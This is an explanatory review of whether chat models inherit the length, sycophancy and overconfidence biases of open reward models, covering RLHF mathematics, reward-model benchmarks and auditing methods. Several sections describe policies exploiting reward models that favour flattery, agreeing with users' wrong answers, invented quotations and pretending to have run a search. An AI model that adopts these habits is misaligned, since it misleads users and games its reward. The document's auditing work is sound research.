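# Do Released Chat Models Share the Biases of Open Reward Models?

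## How a reward model's scores shape a chat model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, a prediction of how much people would prefer that answer. Developers use these scores to train chat models. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Most reward models inside commercial laboratories are private. Others are open, meaning their makers have published the weights (the learned parameters) and anyone can score text with them. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models, many of them open, in *RewardBench 2*. Researchers who audit open reward models find that they tend to score an answer higher for being long, agreeing with the user or sounding confident. Released chat models often write answers with these same traits. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026),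 in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe length as a recurring case, in which learned rewards rise with the length of an answer and models trained on them become wordy.

Linking a chat model's biases to those of a reward model is hard. A chat model may be long-winded because its training rewarded length, but outsiders cannot inspect the rewards used to train most chat models, and the long-windedness could have other causes. The number of possible causes depends on how training works.

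### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model does little except continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model outputs George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training the same base model, answers in two sentences and stops.

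The first part of that change comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them, using the same next-token objective. They then gather preference data by showing an annotator two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. The annotator may be a person or another language model, and the proportion of each is not public for the latest chat models. Both answers may be wrong, and the label usually records only which one the annotator preferred. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but training still reduced each mark to a win or a loss. Developers train a reward model on these labels, then use reinforcement learning to shift the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

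InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, went through these steps with roughly 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and a final stage on 31,000 prompts. Recipes have grown since. Tülu 3 used about a million examples for fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and a final round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, finished with a stage that used checkable rewards for reasoning problems and preference reward models for general requests. ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, and their makers have not released full details.

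A learned reward can therefore influence a released model several times, or only slightly. A model can also pick up habits before any reward is used. Most of the fine-tuning examples for Tülu 3 were synthetic, generated by models such as GPT-4o, and a model that imitates another model's answers picks up their style as well as their content.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

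P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the gap r(A) − r(B), so the result depends only on the gap. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives 62% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the result, so a single score means little without another to compare it with.

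Developers often build the reward model from a copy of the fine-tuned chat model, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes. They add a layer that outputs one number, then train the whole model to make the annotators' recorded verdicts as probable as possible under the formula. As a result, the reward model and the chat model often share a base model. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can work markedly worse when they do not.

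The scores reflect whatever influences the annotators' choices. If annotators pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 62% of the time, the best-fitting scores will put the longer answer 0.5 ahead, although nobody asked for longer answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the premise that a reward model can absorb annotators' biases this way and that later training can amplify them. An exact formula describes this amplification.

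### From scores to habits

Reinforcement learning treats the chat model as a policy, a probability distribution over the answers it might give. Training on reward alone would push the policy towards text the reward model overrates, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the fine-tuned one. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the new policy puts a lot of probability on answers that the old one rarely gave. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point, even where moving away would raise the reward.

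This problem has a known solution, which Rafailov and colleagues restate. The best possible policy gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability is thus proportional to the old one times exp(r/β). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. One can rewrite the objective as a fixed term, which the policy cannot affect, minus β times the divergence between the policy and the one in the formula. A divergence is never negative and vanishes only when two distributions are identical, so no other policy does as well.

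Papers define β differently. Here, β is the strength of the penalty and divides the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) instead uses exp(βr), so a large β means strong optimisation, and its β = 10 corresponds to β = 0.1 in the formula above.

A small bias in a reward model's scores can become a strong bias in the chat model. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one plain and one that flatters the user, which the starting model gives equally often. If the flattering answer scores 0.5 higher, training multiplies its odds by exp(0.5/β). With β = 0.5, the odds become 2.7 to 1, and the flattering answer's share rises from 50% to about 73%. With β = 0.1, the odds become 148 to 1, and the share reaches about 99.3%. For the same gap, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose the flattering answer only 62% of the time. Training at β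 = 1 would reproduce that split, and any smaller β exaggerates it.

The favoured answer's final share also depends on its share in the starting model. The table gives the final share for three starting shares, again with a lead of 0.5 over a single rival.

| Share before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 60% |

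An answer that the starting model gave one time in a hundred stays rare at β = 0.5 but becomes dominant at β = 0.1. An answer with zero probability would stay at zero, because reward training multiplies the probabilities that the model learned in pretraining and fine-tuning.

An outsider who knew the gap in scores would still need β and the scale of the rewards to work out the habit. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. In one of their experiments, they trained a small Llama model with β = 0.02. At that setting, a gap of 0.5 would, at the optimum, mean odds of about 72 billion to one.

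Real prompts have far more than two possible answers, and a habit is a feature that many of those answers share. Shapira and colleagues prove that reward training, at its optimum, makes a feature more common exactly when the feature correlates positively with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers. Under weak training (a large β), this means that a feature becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. Under strong training, comparing averages can give the wrong prediction, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. A reward model may on average score corrections of a user's mistake above agreement with it, and still push the policy towards agreement if a few agreeable answers score extremely well. The size of the shift also depends on how evenly the starting model's answers were split. If it almost always corrects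 the mistake, the probability of agreement is small to begin with, so multiplying it has less effect.

All this describes an ideal optimum. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, approximates it when training runs close to convergence and the network is flexible enough. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the network cannot represent the ideal policy and rewards only mark an answer as valid or invalid, a small β drives the model to concentrate its probability on fewer and fewer valid answers. So the percentages above show how sensitive the outcome is to β, but a real training run may fall short of them or narrow the model's range of answers in ways the formula does not predict.

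### Other uses of scores and preferences

A developer can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the chat model generates N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged, but in a similar method called rejection sampling, developers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers. Lambert reports that successful versions of rejection sampling have generated 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

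Best-of-N selection depends only on how the rewards rank the answers. In the two-answer example, flattery loses only if all N draws are plain, so it wins about 94% of the time with N = 4 and 99.9% with N = 10, whether it scores 0.5 or 0.005 higher. The unknown scale of the rewards therefore doesn't affect the result, but even a very small bias can decide it if the bias is consistent.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry model. Developers can therefore train the chat model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but a bias in the pairs can still reach the chat model.

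### Bias, exploitation and common cause

A bias here is a systematic preference for a feature of an answer beyond what careful human judges or correctness would justify. Some preference for length can be justified, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it gives no further information about an answer's true worth to anyone who already knows the prompt and the answer's other features. Length can accompany quality often enough to count as relevant under this definition, even when a reward model scores it too highly. Agreement is easier to define, and Shapira and colleagues count it as sycophancy only when the belief agreed with is false.

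Exploitation happens when a policy shows a feature more often because it was trained to raise a reward that overvalues that feature, as in the example of the flattering answer. A reward model and a chat model can also share a bias through a common cause, such as shared data or pretraining, without one passing it to the other. In either case, an outside observer can see the same thing: an open reward model scores flattery highly, and a released chat model flatters. Even for sycophancy, which many studies report increases after preference training, Shapira and colleagues call the evidence mostly observational and say that it does not cleanly separate the possible causes.

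Three explanations could account for the overlap, and more than one may hold for the same feature. Chat models may have learned to exploit private reward models that overvalue the same features as the open ones. Open reward models and chat models may have learned the same biases from the same preference data. Or both may have inherited those biases from pretraining.

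## How a reward model is tested for bias

A researcher can test an open reward model for bias by giving it two answers to the same prompt and comparing their scores. The answers need to differ in the suspected feature and in little else. Comparing a correct answer with a wrong one would measure accuracy instead.

### Accuracy benchmarks

The best-known benchmarks for reward models measure accuracy. In RewardBench (2024), which became the most widely used, each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and the score is the share of prompts on which the reward model ranks the better one higher. Random guessing would score 50%. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) criticises how researchers built such benchmarks. To save money, researchers often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognising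 the strong model's style.

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unused questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. Models that led the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the best published average, 84.1%.

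| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | Skywork model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the correct result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It handles a harmful request as a written rubric requires | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It responds to the question the user asked | 98.4 |
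| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally valid answers | 81.2 |

The Ties domain tests whether a reward model has arbitrary preferences among equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and the model should score all of them above any wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 3.0, "violet" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0, the model meets both conditions. If "violet" scores only 1.5, the order is still correct, but the model fails the second condition because "red" and "violet" are 1.5 points apart, while "violet" and "brown" are only 0.5 apart.

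The Ties domain comes closest to testing for bias, but its valid answers differ in which correct item they name. No domain varies length, agreement with the user or confidence while holding the rest of the answer fixed. A reward model could therefore add a full point to every longer answer and still get a perfect accuracy score, as long as right answers otherwise scored more than a point higher than wrong ones. Reinforcement learning would still amplify that bonus. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured length, sycophancy and overconfidence biases in five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and found that all three persist.

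RM-Bench varies style directly. Liu and colleagues collected right and wrong answers, most of them written by GPT-4o, to questions in chat, code, math and safety. They produced three versions of each answer: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. They compared every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one, making nine comparisons for each pair of answers. In the "easy" comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the "normal" ones the styles match, and in the "hard" ones the wrong answer is more elaborate. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three.

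| Model (2024 results) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The first model, an earlier Skywork release, had the highest average accuracy of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, but did worse than chance on the hard comparisons. The other two have almost identical averages, which don't show that one favours elaborate answers and the other plain ones.

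RM-Bench covers only length and Markdown. It also doesn't isolate length exactly, because the short answers are GPT-4o's summaries of the detailed ones. In the chat domain, the correct answers shrink from about 350 tokens to 40 and lose some content.

### Counterfactual pairs

An auditor could instead collect ordinary answers and check whether scores rise with length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues consider this insufficient because a correlation can combine the effects of several features. A longer answer may also contain more facts, examples and lists, any of which could raise its score.

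Reading the answers closely is not a reliable substitute for testing, because a plausible explanation of a score is weak evidence of what the reward model rewards. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another, then edited the answers to test each explanation. An explanation passed if adding the named feature to the lower-scoring answer raised its score and removing the feature from the higher-scoring answer lowered that score. Across three reward models, only 35 to 38% of the explanations passed both tests, though clumsy edits may account for some of the failures.

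A counterfactual pair is two answers to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues create these pairs with a protocol called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). A language model first rewrites an answer to add the feature, for example flattery. It may also fix a typo or smooth a clumsy sentence, and the reward model may respond to those changes. The language model therefore rewrites the answer a second time, without the flattery, and the auditor compares the two rewrites.

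Suppose the original answer scores 1.0, the flattering rewrite 1.6 and the second rewrite 1.4. The flattering rewrite scores 0.6 points more than the original, but 0.4 of that comes from rewriting alone, so flattery accounts for only 0.2. This correction is accurate only to the extent that both rewrites introduce the same side effects.

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the protocol to five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature, chosen to suit it. For sycophancy, every question expressed an opinion that the answer could flatter, such as the view that modern art is lazy. Three people then judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

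Two measures summarise the results. For pair i, let dᵢ be the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version. Let hᵢ be 1 if the human majority prefers the version with more of the feature, and 0 otherwise. The symbol 1[dᵢ > 0] equals 1 when dᵢ is positive and 0 when it is not. For N pairs,

skew rate = (1/N) Σ 1[dᵢ > 0]

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |1[dᵢ > 0] − hᵢ|

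The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the reward model's ranking differs from the human majority's. Here are both rates for five invented pairs, each with a plain and a flattering version.

| Pair | Plain score | Flattering score | d | Human votes for flattery | Do model and majority agree? |
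|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | +0.7 | 1 of 3 | No |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | +0.1 | 0 of 3 | No |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 2 of 3 | No |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | +0.8 | 2 of 3 | Yes |

The reward model scores the flattering version higher in four of the five pairs, so its skew rate is 80%. People prefer the flattering version in three pairs, so the human skew rate is 60%. The model's scores go against the majority preference on pairs 1, 3 and 4, which gives a miscalibration rate of 60%.

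The reward model's excess lean towards flattery is only 20 points, much less than its miscalibration rate, because its disagreements with the human majority partly cancel out. In pairs 1 and 3 it scores the flattering response higher when the majority prefers the other, and in pair 4 it does the reverse. A high miscalibration rate can therefore come from scattered errors with no consistent lean, so an auditor has to compare the model's skew rate with the human skew rate to establish a bias.

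A high skew rate does not prove bias either, since people may want the feature. The preference models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose structured answers in 89.5% of pairs, but structure was also the feature on which reward models agreed most with people, with a miscalibration rate of about 15%.

Both measures ignore the size of d, so pair 3 counts as much as pair 5, although reinforcement learning would exploit a gap of 0.8 far more than a gap of 0.1. With 100 pairs, a skew rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way from sampling alone. Where people are evenly divided, a majority of three is nearly random, so even an excellent reward model would often disagree with it.

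### Automated search

Auditors who work from a fixed list find only the biases that someone thought to test. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) instead uses exhaustive token search, which scores every possible one-token answer to a prompt. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy use language models to search among features that can be described in a sentence in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026). They applied their method to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2.

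Wang and colleagues began with 20 topics, such as Python debugging or questions about events that never happened, and had language models write user prompts for each. Six open chat models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. The researchers then gave another language model the answers with the scores reversed, and it proposed features that might explain the differences. They reversed the scores so that this model would look for faults in answers the reward model had scored highly.

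For each proposed feature, a language model rewrote answers to include it, and Wang and colleagues computed two numbers. The first, bias strength, is the average of d. In the flattery example, it would be (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.8)/5, or 0.34. The second is the share of pairs in which a judge, Anthropic's chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. A feature counts as a bias if its bias strength is above zero and the judge prefers it less than half the time. If we used the human majorities in the example instead of the judge, the flattering version would win 60% of the pairs, so flattery would not count as a bias.

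The search then discards features that do badly on either number and keeps those closest to the best available combinations of high reward and low approval. A language model writes four variations of each feature it keeps, and the cycle repeats. After the last round, Wang and colleagues tested the remaining features on new prompts, using rewriting models from three companies. They also manually removed duplicates and features that people would not find undesirable.

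Seventeen candidate features, from seven of the 20 topics, reached a final test on unseen prompts. They included ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and quoting a named official without a citation. Ten of the 17 passed, which required a statistically significant effect with at least two of the three rewriting models, for both the reward model and the judge.

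The strangest bias was towards putting three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search reached it by chance. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling errors as a feature. Spelling errors lowered the reward model's score by 0.40 on average, and a variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing between words, raised the score by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although the judge preferred them in only 3% of pairs. The effect also appeared on most, but not all, conversational topics that called for plain text.

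Such a quirk may never reach a chat model, because none of the ordinary answers that Wang and colleagues sampled contained triple spaces. Even at β = 0.1, a lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds by only about 60, so a pattern that occurs once in a million answers would rise to about 60 in a million. Another of the 17 candidates, pretending to have run a search, already appeared in 14.8% of sampled answers on its topic, so training has far more to amplify.

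A more worrying finding is that the reward model favors invented detail. One prompt asked whether an update to the video game Elden Ring had secretly let players on different platforms play together. The original answer was that the model could not verify this, and the rewrite added a made-up statement from the game's developer. After the search found made-up quotations like this one, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader feature by hand, specific but false detail about a fictitious event, and tested it separately from the 17. Adding such detail raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the response with it in only 15.6% of pairs.

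The search can miss biases. Wang and colleagues tested the first step by planting artificial biases, and it proposed them most reliably when a feature appeared in some of the sampled answers but not others. It cannot propose a feature that no sampled answer contains, though later variations may introduce one. Results also depend on the prompts. Across a broad mixture of prompts, the Skywork model favoured only bold text among seven formatting features, but on requests for how-to guides it also strongly favoured lists.

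The pairs are also less well controlled than those made with RATE because, to save money, Wang and colleagues compared each rewrite with the original answer, without a second rewrite to cancel side effects. Using three rewriting models guards against the quirks of any one model, but not against changes that all three tend to make.

### A chat model as the standard

The search depends on Claude's judgement of what is undesirable. Human votes would be expensive because each full search tested 320 features. Collecting three votes on each of 100 pairs for each feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, would require 96,000 judgements for a single topic. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as the judge is capable and broadly shares human values, and they print examples so that readers can check for themselves.

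That defence is convincing for triple spaces. It is weaker for another candidate, which is suggesting that someone who believes a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. Some readers would find this patronising and others considerate. Wang and colleagues checked the list by hand, but they did not collect votes from independent judges.

The opposite error is harder to detect. If the judge favors the same undesirable feature as the reward model, the feature's win rate rises above half and the search discards it. Chat models do have such preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as judges, chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a later model and may do better, but it is also a released chat model. If released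 chat models share the biases of open reward models, a search that uses a chat model as its judge will tend to miss those biases.

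## What the tests find on length, agreement and confidence

Most of the numbers on these three features come from two audits. In one, Fein and colleagues tested five open reward models. Skywork-Llama-8B is the RewardBench 2 leader described above. Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B share its training pipeline but started from Qwen3 base models of different sizes. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes from the Allen Institute for AI. DeBERTa, a 2023 release from the OpenAssistant project, is built on the small network of the same name and scores only 26.4% on RewardBench 2, about the same as guessing.

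Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four earlier models built on versions of Llama and Gemma. All four were trained on the same older Skywork collection of 80,000 preference pairs. The published figures are averages over the four models, which can hide differences between them.

### Length

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used grade-school math problems, because padding a correct solution does not make it wrong. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would rank the original and expanded versions above the incorrect solution equally often.

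| Model | Concise correct solution beats the wrong one | Padded correct solution beats the wrong one | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa cannot tell correct solutions from wrong ones here when they are similar in length. Padding the correct solutions raises its accuracy to 83.7%, so it would look competent in a test where the correct answers were always long. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and AllenAI-Llama-8B often scores a short wrong solution above a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues note that the developers of these four models curated their training data to remove a preference for long answers, and argue that such efforts can overcorrect. Part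 of the drop on padded solutions may be justified, since a fairly small model wrote them and any mistakes it introduced would also lower their scores.

Among ordinary answers, the newer models still seem to score longer ones higher. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores have a rank correlation with length of 0.267, where 1 means a longer answer always scores higher and 0 means there is no such trend. The correlation is 0.369 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which penalizes padding the most, and 0.611 for DeBERTa.

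A reward model can penalise padding and still show this correlation between length and score, partly because longer answers often contain more information. Lamparth and colleagues cite findings that scores rise with length when the extra text carries information, and that the rise flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. Padding adds words but little new information to solutions that are already longer than that.

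The correlation also pools answers to different prompts. Suppose a question about a capital city gets answers of 10 and 40 words, scoring 1.0 and 0.8, and a request to explain vaccines gets answers of 200 and 300 words, scoring 3.0 and 2.9. The shorter answer scores higher on both prompts, yet the rank correlation between length and score over all four answers is 0.6. Reward models learn from pairs that share a prompt, so that training does not determine how scores compare across prompts. A chat model also cannot raise its reward through these differences, because it has no control over which prompts it receives.

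Comparing answers to the same prompt removes this effect. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each of 512 general instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. With all the answers pooled, the absolute correlation between score and length averaged 0.316 across the five models. Within prompts it averaged 0.10, with Skywork-Llama-8B at +0.134 and AllenAI-Llama-8B at −0.061. In the same test on math problems, the correlations for all four newer models were within 0.03 of zero. At the lengths a chat model would normally produce, then, the newer models are close to neutral about length on math and only mildly biased on general instructions. The heavy penalties appear when someone pads a solution to nearly three times its length.

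Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from inside the models. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the score from them. The researchers averaged the activations for padded solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and rescaled the difference to length one. The result, p, is the direction in which activations move as solutions get wordier. They then replaced the activations h of each answer with

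h′ = h − α(p·h)p

where p·h is how far h extends along p. Setting α to 1 removes that component entirely, and the reward model needs no retraining.

This raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and barely changed its accuracy on concise ones. It made little difference to Skywork-Llama-8B, which had the smallest penalty to begin with. DeBERTa lost its preference for length and, with it, its apparent skill on padded solutions, where its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. Its correlation on RewardBench 2 also dropped, from 0.611 to 0.067. AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441, which makes sense if the component had been lowering the scores of long answers.

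The earlier reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested have the more familiar bias toward longer answers. The researchers had GPT-4o lengthen answers to ordinary questions, with instructions to change nothing else. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of human raters preferred it in 33.7%. The 26-point gap is too wide to be explained by sampling error in 100 pairs. This result doesn't contradict the math experiment, because the newer Skywork models had different training data and the math experiment compared long right answers with short wrong ones, not two versions of the same answer.

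People dislike padding but are not necessarily indifferent to length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) observes that people often favour more detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and questions whether the correlation between length and human preference is zero. A developer who forced the correlation between length and a reward model's scores to zero might remove something people want.

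People more clearly share the reward models' preference for structure, since they chose the more structured answer as often as the models did. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had added structure, the models' disagreement with people rose by 4.7 points. That rise is within sampling error, but it gives no reason to think the original preference needed correcting.

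### Agreement

A reward model can favour agreement in two ways. It can score an answer higher for repeating a user's mistake or for sounding supportive.

Fein and colleagues tested whether a user's stated opinion changes a reward model's scores, using multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks covering math, academic subjects, general facts and mixed reasoning tasks. They kept only the questions on which a reward model gave the right option its highest score when the user expressed no opinion. They then added "I think the answer is", followed by a right or a wrong option, to the user's message and scored the answers again. A reward model whose ranking stayed the same would score the user's option highest every time it was right and never when it was wrong.

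| Model | Favours the user's option when it is wrong | Favours the user's option when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

All five models favour the user's wrong answer on a substantial share of questions that they had ranked correctly before the user gave one. DeBERTa favours the user's answer about equally often whether it is right or wrong, so its scores are almost no guide to correctness once the user has answered. AllenAI-Llama-8B is sycophantic in a more ordinary way. It nearly always favours the user's answer when it is right, but it also does so more than half the time when it is wrong.

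Sycophancy varies widely by subject, which the averages don't show. Skywork-Llama-8B favours the user's wrong option on 51.0% of the math questions but only 11.7% of those from PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers. The rates for AllenAI-Llama-8B are 75.6% and 26.5%. Auditing these models only on factual questions would make them look much less sycophantic than auditing them on math.

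The test uses only questions that the model first ranked correctly, to exclude cases where deferring to the user would be reasonable. Some of these cases can remain, because a model that scored the four options at random would still put the right one first a quarter of the time, and deferring is reasonable when the first ranking was a guess. This problem is greatest for DeBERTa, the weakest of the five models. Skywork-Qwen-8B is less affected but still favors the user's error in almost a quarter of cases.

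The correction that worked for length fails for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues computed a direction from answers that agreed with the user's suggestion minus answers that disagreed, and removed it in the same way. On the mixed reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of following a wrong suggestion fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But the model also made less use of correct suggestions. When it had ranked a wrong option first, a correct suggestion moved it to the right one in 16.8% of cases, down from 57.0%. In math, AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse on both measures after the correction. It followed wrong suggestions 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%, and correct suggestions moved it from a wrong option to the right one in 27.6% of cases, down from 96.3%.

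The direction measures agreement, and agreeing with a user who is right produces much the same activations as agreeing with one who is wrong. Fein and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier to tell the two cases apart. Its score is the chance that it rates a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77, depending on the reward model, while the same kind of classifier scored 0.84 to 1.00 at separating padded from concise solutions. A developer therefore can't remove sycophancy from these models by subtracting a single component. The reward model would have to judge whether the user is right, which is much harder than detecting agreement.

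The result is different for agreeable wording. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make answers to opinionated questions more agreeable without overdoing it. People preferred the agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models preferred it slightly less often. By the comparison of skew rates, these four reward models have no bias towards agreeable wording, although chat models used as judges do.

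Still, the models disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of these pairs. Much of that could be noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among the three raters by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three raters voting by coin toss would average 75%. The actual raters averaged 74.1% on sycophancy and 71.9% on length, after the researchers had dropped ties and three-way splits. Votes this scattered make the majority on any one pair unreliable, but the overall rates are more reliable. If the raters had voted by coin toss on length, the longer version would have won about half the pairs instead of a third.

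### Confidence

A good reward model should favour a confident answer only when the answer is right. Fein and colleagues turn this into an ordering. Let C be a correct answer stated plainly, C+U the same answer with an expression of uncertainty, and I and I+U the corresponding incorrect answers. A reward model that is capable of the task should give

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

Hedging makes a right answer less useful, but it improves a wrong one by warning the reader. Correctness matters more than hedging, so a hedged right answer should always rank above a wrong one.

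To test for a bias toward confidence, the researchers placed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an option and compared it with the plain "The answer is", using the same four benchmarks as for agreement. The models nearly always scored wrong answers higher without the hedge, the reverse of the desired ordering. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version in 0.7% of the math comparisons and 2.4% of those on academic subjects. Across five models and four benchmarks, the hedged version scored higher more than half the time in only one of the 20 combinations, AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA (62.6%).

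Hedging also causes some right answers to score below wrong ones. Accuracy, how often the right answer outscores a wrong one, fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when only the right answer contained the hedge. Skywork-Llama-8B dropped from about 73% to 46%, so it scored the hedged right answer below the unhedged wrong one more often than not. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it started at about 50% and had little room to fall.

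| Model | Fall in accuracy when the right answer is hedged (points) | Correlation between favoured confidence label and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.35 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 0.07 |

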